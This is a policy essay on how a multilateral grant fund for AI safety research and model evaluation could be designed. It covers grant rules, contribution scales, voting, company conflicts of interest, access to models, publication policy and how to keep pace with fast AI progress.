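Looking only at the funds that survive can reverse a conclusion about which rule works better. Suppose ten new funds adopt a strict global test. Seven never raise enough money to start, and the other three do well. Another ten adopt a looser rule. Eight of them survive, and four of those do well. Among the survivors, the strict test looks better, with three successes out of three against four out of eight. Among all 20 funds, the looser rule does slightly better, with four successes out of ten against three out of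 ten.

The same problem occurs within a fund, as with the GEF's approved projects and CGIAR's most successful crop varieties. Funds also commission many of their own reviews and choose when to publicise the results.

Good documentation can also make a fund look worse. The GEF's own evaluators exposed its trouble with incremental costs, while the Human Frontier Science Program's cleaner reputation rests partly on a review that it commissioned and summarised itself. Some of the apparent difference between the two may come from how closely each was examined.

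The World Bank's evaluators avoided part of this bias by choosing their 36 programmes at random. Few had defined their intended results. Most had objectives only for spending or outputs, usually without measures that anyone could check, so the evaluators could not say whether the typical trust fund had achieved much.

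## How a multilateral fund for AI safety research and evaluation could be built

Proposals for a joint AI safety body are often as vague about their intended results as the World Bank's trust funds. Many use the label "CERN for AI", which GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, notes could mean a central facility, a distributed network or a way to share costs, for safety research or for training new models. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, thinks the idea lacks support mainly because nobody has produced a detailed plan that suits both companies and governments.

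### What the main proposals would buy

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN and on ITER, an international nuclear fusion project. The paper's contributors included researchers from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The laboratory would spend its money on computing power, engineers and leading researchers, who would study frontier models under agreements with the developers. According to Chatham House, supporters of an international research body of this kind include the scientist Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's institute.

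Some versions would also build frontier models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one plan in which only a joint laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ computing operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is 2.5 times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power to compete with the leading developers. Such projects would cost far more than safety research, and their members would also pursue commercial or strategic advantage.

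A second proposal is a multilateral research institute, which the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) set out a plan for it. An American university would host the institute, the National Science Foundation would be its main sponsor, and like-minded governments would contribute money, staff, data or equipment according to their means. The money would pay for a laboratory, fellowships and workshops. The agenda was much wider than safety and included economic growth and American leadership. The foundation's existing AI institutes each receive up to $4 million a year, so $300 million a year could support 75 institutes of that size.

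A grant fund would pay for work at existing universities, companies and non-profits, so it could start without its own building. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would pay evaluators to test AI companies' models, with most of the money coming from those companies. In cybersecurity, the small Common Good Cyber Fund already pools money from an American philanthropy and five foreign ministries, and expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026).

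Governments could also pool money through a network of national AI safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which such a network would oversee audits of powerful models and could pause their development. The pooled money would pay for common tests, joint exercises and staff in countries without an institute. Mid-sized countries could start regionally. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* describes a discussion at the 2026 India summit about pooling resources and a safety network in South-East Asia. But a network of institutes might not support outside researchers. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the German and Japanese institutes test models but do not fund external research.

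A grant fund could pay for most of what the other designs offer, including projects at national institutes, and would be easier to close if it failed. A laboratory makes more sense if the research needs a large, secure computing facility that no existing institution can provide. The rest of this design therefore assumes a grant fund of $300 million a year. By comparison, the Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropies spend around $200 million a year on AI safety and security research.

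### Four projects under three rules

Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI safety the three ways in which contributions combine to produce a public good. Assessment standards need efforts from many countries, basic monitoring is limited by the weakest contributor, and a breakthrough in making models robust is a best-shot good, which depends on the single most successful effort. These distinctions help a fund's designers decide how many teams to support, but they also need to know how much of the benefit stays with the country that hosts the work.

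The amounts in the following example are invented and are in millions of dollars. The project would be the host's only work in each area.

| Work | Cost | Benefit to the host | Benefit to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | 10 | 1 | 50 |
| Shared evaluation tools | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| National testing capacity | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Tests in a local language | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The host gains little from the alignment research because everyone can read it. National testing capacity helps the host's ministries avoid unsafe products, but it may also produce warnings for others. Tests in a local language fall between these two cases. One researcher told the Paris Peace Forum that existing tests come mainly from English-speaking and richer countries and "systematically under-measure risks elsewhere".

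All four projects are worth doing, because their total benefits exceed their costs. The three rules nevertheless lead to very different grants.

| Work | Global-only | Local-only | Incremental-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | 10 | None | 9 |
| Shared evaluation tools | 6 | None | 4 |
| National testing capacity | None | 8 | None |
| Tests in a local language | None | None | 1 |
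| Total | 16 | 8 | 14 |

Under the global-only rule, the board compares the benefit to other countries with the full cost. It funds the research and the tools but pays 3 more than the hosts needed, and it rejects the language tests, which cost 4 and would bring a total benefit of 6. Under the local-only rule, it spends all its money on testing capacity that the host had good reason to build for itself, and gives nothing to the two most valuable projects.

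The incremental-cost rule does best in theory, since all four projects go ahead for 14. However, the host must pay 8 for its testing capacity, which a poor government may be unable to afford even if the laboratory would be very useful. The rule also requires the board to estimate what each project is worth to its host. For published research, that would mean a long argument over a deduction of 1, and the GEF's experience suggests that the resulting estimate would be unreliable.

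If the host can't afford the testing capacity, the global-only rule excludes projects with a net value of 8 out of a possible 65. This loss is modest overall but falls entirely on the testing and language work, which poorer countries are likely to need most. The result also depends on the invented figures. If better testing in one country were worth 9 to others instead of 4, it would pass the global-only rule.

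### Two windows with different conditions

The board could avoid most of these problems by dividing the fund into two windows. A research window would pay the full cost of work that people in other countries can use, wherever the best team is based. A capacity window would pay most of the cost of testing in low- and lower-middle-income countries. In return, those countries would share their methods, results and reports of serious incidents with other members.

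If the capacity window paid three-quarters of the cost of the testing and language work, the fund would spend 9 on that work and 16 on the research and tools. The host would need to find only 3, and all four projects could go ahead. The fund's total of 25 is much more than the 14 under the incremental-cost rule, partly because the fund would pay costs that a richer host could have covered. Spending the capacity window's money on a second alignment project as good as the first would also bring far more benefit.

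Governments would therefore need another reason to create the capacity window. They might create it because good tools are useless in a country where nobody can run them, or because developing countries may not support a fund that pays only laboratories in rich countries. Neither reason justifies an open-ended commitment, so members could fix the split in advance, for example at $240 million for research and $60 million for capacity.

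The GEF's separate funds for adaptation are a precedent for separate funding windows, although some of their projects also draw on the main trust fund and must satisfy both sets of rules. An AI fund could avoid this by assigning each application to one window at the start.

### A contribution scale for $300 million a year

Governments could base their shares on national income, as they do at CERN, or on the size of their AI industries. The table uses five invented members. Country A is home to the leading developers, B has a large economy but few AI companies, and C hosts many data centres. D is a middle-income country, and E is small and poor.

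| Country | Share of income | Payment by income ($ million) | Payment by AI revenue ($ million) | Payment by computing power ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 120 | 225 | 180 |
| B | 30% | 90 | 30 | 36 |
| C | 10% | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| D | 19% | 57 | 30 | 24 |
| E | 1% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Charging countries by AI revenue seems fair, because those with the most revenue profit most from the technology and their companies create much of the risk. Similarly, the ozone fund billed only developed countries, which had made and used most of the harmful chemicals. But a company can book its revenue in another country, and governments would have to agree on which income counts as AI revenue. CERN's contribution scale uses national incomes from several years earlier, and the same delay would make a scale based on AI revenue badly out of date.

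Computing power is easier to count, since it depends on physical chips from a small number of suppliers. But C would pay $60 million because of data centres that may mainly serve A's companies. C would also have a reason to report fewer chips or discourage new data centres.

Basing shares on national income makes the fund least dependent on A. If A refused to join, the other four would have to pay two-thirds more to keep the budget at $300 million. Under the AI revenue scale, their payments would have to quadruple. Governments also know the income scale from the UN, so they would have less to negotiate. In a new fund without a treaty, the shares would only be expectations, as in the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund. Signed multi-year pledges would make the fund's income more predictable.

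AI companies could contribute separately. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would raise $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. At that rate, raising the whole $300 million would take $600 billion of capital spending, or six companies contributing $50 million each. Raising a fifth of the budget, $60 million, would take $120 billion. Income from a levy would rise and fall with the industry's spending, as the Adaptation Fund's income did with the carbon price, so a levy would be safer as a supplement to government money than as a replacement for it.

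### Votes and the choice of projects

The contribution scale also affects voting power. Under the GEF's rule, a proposal needs support from 60 per cent of members and from members providing 60 per cent of contributions. If the fund adopted this rule and based payments on income, the other four countries could narrowly outvote A. If it based payments on AI revenue or computing power, A could block any proposal alone, so countries that want A's industry to pay the most may be giving A a veto.

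CERN gives each member one vote whatever it pays, which Chatham House thinks helps protect CERN from domination by one country. Equal voting blocs for donors and recipients, like the ozone fund's, would give recipients a stronger voice, but a voluntary AI fund would depend more on its large contributors. Requiring a double majority for decisions on the budget and membership would be a reasonable compromise, provided contributions are based on national income.

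Governments should have less say over individual grants. Zhang and colleagues propose that members set broad priorities and that an independent academic committee choose the projects. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar division for a European body, in which member countries would have ultimate control and two expert boards would oversee the direction of the work. Governments have been willing to fund CEPI, whose board has a majority of independent members. They may be less comfortable with grants that could reveal weaknesses in their own companies' products, which is another reason not to let them make those decisions.

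The fund could start with a small group of members. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the UN's new dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The dialogue does not meet again until May 2027. A smaller group could agree on a fund sooner and publish the conditions for joining, although members that join later would have had no part in writing the rules.

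### Companies as contributors

Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators paid by developers with Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to act on signs of fraud. Under their plan, the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. It would also assign them to a different company after a set period, because a long relationship can create dependence even when the company isn't paying the evaluators.

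The IAEA's dues are a good precedent for separating payment from inspection. The Alignment Project's experience with OpenAI suggests that a public body can accept a developer's money without letting it choose grants. But if companies supplied most of the budget and could leave at any time, together they would still have influence that none of them had alone. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to manage the fund, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body, convene the fund's founders and provide the first money. That would put the industry in a strong position when the fund sets its rules.

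The members could cap company contributions at a fifth of the fund's income and give companies no vote and no right to earmark their money. Evaluators and expert advisers would have to declare any shares in AI companies and any recent employment by them. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models best, but somebody who owns shares in a developer should not decide on grants to test its models. Governments have conflicts of interest too. A minister from a country with a leading AI company may want the fund to examine that company's foreign competitors first.

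### Access to models and computing power

Researchers need different kinds of access for different work. Ho and colleagues thought that researchers could run many evaluations through an ordinary online connection, which lets them send requests to a model without receiving a copy. Research on how a model reaches its answers requires access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but may not require the newest model. A fund could therefore support much research without asking for a developer's most valuable secrets. Tests before release are harder because they require the newest model.

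A single access agreement covering all the fund's grantees would save small teams from negotiating with each developer. It could specify how long they have access, which versions they can test and what security they must provide. But the fund's money would give it little bargaining power. CEPI got its best terms from partners that needed its grants, and large AI developers do not need a share of $300 million. Governments would have to require access by law or make it a condition of selling in their markets. The Paris Peace Forum reports that some jurisdictions are moving towards compulsory access, but mainly for regulators and evaluators they approve. Members could use the fund to nominate such evaluators jointly.

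A shortage of computing power can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt. An evaluator who can afford ten independent attempts has a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one succeed (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a hundred attempts, the chance is more than 99 per cent. An attacker with more money may therefore discover an ability that the official evaluator missed.

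The fund could rent computing power in bulk, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for their institute's early years, and build its own facility only if renting became too expensive or insecure. Chatham House points out that an AI centre can add chips in stages, whereas CERN's largest accelerator took a decade to design and build. Renting from companies whose models it tests would create another conflict of interest, so the fund should use more than one supplier and pay each in cash.

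### What the fund should publish

The research window pays for global benefits, and other countries cannot benefit from results they never see. Publication should therefore be the normal rule, with exceptions for particular risks:

- Grantees publish general methods and software as soon as they are ready.
- National institutes share some test questions privately, because developers could train their models to answer published ones.
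- An evaluator who finds a way around a safeguard tells the developer first, and publishes an account after a fixed period.
- Results that could help somebody make a weapon go only to institutes with suitable security.

The nuclear test-ban organization also restricts what it shares, but it sends the same data to every signatory. An AI fund may not be able to do this with its most dangerous results, since some members could misuse them or lack secure systems. Developers could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous. A committee with no members from companies should decide what to withhold, and each restriction should expire unless the committee renews it.

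Ho and colleagues suggest rewarding members for joining by letting them jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This might attract governments, but if a safety technique turned out to be profitable, it would be hard to treat it as a public good. The grant contract should require open publication of safety methods before anyone knows their commercial value.

### When the fund should close

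A closing date forces governments to decide whether a fund is still useful. Without one, a fund can sit idle, as many World Bank trust funds have. But an early closing date for the ozone fund might have left factories half converted, because the fund took on new work as countries replaced one harmful gas with another.

An AI fund could put research and evaluation on different timetables. Research grants could end after eight years unless members voted to renew them, with an outside review in the sixth year. Evaluation will be needed for as long as developers release new models, so it should eventually move to a permanent body funded by regular dues.

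Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility of an endowment, which a fund would invest to cover its spending from the returns. Their example, the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation, spent 95 per cent of its annual budget on research grants, but its endowment had not increased since 1984, while research had become more expensive. At a return of 4 per cent, an AI fund would need an endowment of $7.5 billion to spend $300 million a year. Governments are unlikely to provide that much for a field in which nobody knows what research will be useful in ten years.

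Whatever date they choose, members should keep enough money to finish existing grants. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the research fund it financed disappeared within nine months of its creation. The Paris Peace Forum says the fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety and that researchers lost their funding overnight.

### Whether money is what the field lacks

After consulting researchers and funders in ten countries about cyber risks, the Paris Peace Forum concluded that the way money reaches researchers is a bigger problem than the amount. Proposals in this area often fit neither AI programmes nor computer security programmes. The Forum has an interest in this conclusion because it is recruiting funders for its own effort to coordinate the research. But researchers also reported a lack of access to models and a shortage of people with expertise in both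 fields, which money alone may not solve.

A fund that enters a small field with $300 million may mainly drive up salaries. It could also take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they may be able to prevent a mistake directly. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments to reduce this loss, but these would bring back the conflicts of interest the fund is trying to avoid. Training new people is slower but safer, and the fund could offer fellowships to specialists in fields such as computer security. It could start at $100 million a year and grow with the number of good proposals. Starting small would also show whether access, rather than money, was holding the work back.

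### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some research makes AI both safer and more powerful. A model that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to cause accidents but can also do more work for a criminal. Blomquist and colleagues say researchers can separate work such as monitoring tools, test procedures, incident response and shutdown mechanisms from new capabilities. They consider much alignment research, improvements in reliability and some advanced evaluation hard to separate.

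A fund would do better to assess each proposal individually than to support only safety work that can be separated from AI development, which would exclude much of the alignment research that supports the fund's claim to global benefits. Reviewers should ask whether the work would reduce risk more than it speeds up development, and whether a developer would pay for it anyway. Some reviewers should come from outside the AI field, because reviewers will sometimes misjudge proposals and ordinary product research is easy to label as "safety".

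### Rivals that will not share

A government may worry that its rivals will use shared safety research to build better weapons, or will spend their own money on capabilities while it pays for safety. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country protects itself by holding back, though all would be safer if they cooperated. Another analysis from Chatham House argues that middle-sized countries have become less willing to support strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology.

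The test-ban organization shows that rivals can share data about a danger they all recognise, at least when the data reveal little about their own technology. In AI, tests for dangerous capabilities and accident reports come closest to meeting these conditions, while methods for training better models are furthest from meeting them. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in May that OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. A company's support does not commit either government, and a fund that waited for both might never begin. The fund could publish its basic tests for everyone, share more sensitive work among members, and let the two countries take part in the basic testing without joining the sensitive work.

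### Whether a fund could keep up

AI may change a great deal in the three or four years between replenishments. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held and AI could complete one-hour tasks when governments made their pledges, then three years and nine doublings later it could complete 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work.

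This forecast is extremely sensitive to the rate. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks alone fell from eight months in late 2025 to 4.7 months in early 2026, according to the Paris Peace Forum.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Doublings in four years | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 4.7 months | 7.7 | 10.2 | About 1,200 times |
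| 8 months | 4.5 | 6 | 64 times |

The measure itself is also uncertain. It usually gives the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time, and real work is often less orderly than a test. METR, which developed the best-known version, said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another four years. Even so, a fund that fixes its topics at each replenishment would probably be paying for outdated tests by the end of the funding period.

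Governments can pledge money for four years without deciding in the first year how to spend it. The delay between a researcher's application and the first payment is easier to shorten. An American philanthropic funder told the Paris Peace Forum that this took five months at best, and blamed board approval and payments to foreign organisations in particular. The Pandemic Fund's latest round and the Alignment Project's first both took longer.

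An AI fund could let its staff approve grants of up to $1 million. It could also reserve a fifth of each year's money for subjects that emerge after the main call for proposals. It could sign standing contracts with several evaluators so that, when a developer offered a new model, they could begin work without first applying for a grant. The board would review the subjects every six months and examine large grants itself.

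Faster decisions may be worse, but slow reviews are not especially consistent either. The Paris Peace Forum cites research in which agreement between two reviewers of the same proposal was close to random. The Volkswagen Foundation has used a lottery to choose among applications that passed a quality threshold. A lottery would save time on close decisions and make it harder for contributors to influence them, although a government might struggle to explain it to taxpayers. The fund should still pay for a full review of large grants and pre-release tests, where a poor choice could waste millions or expose a dangerous model.
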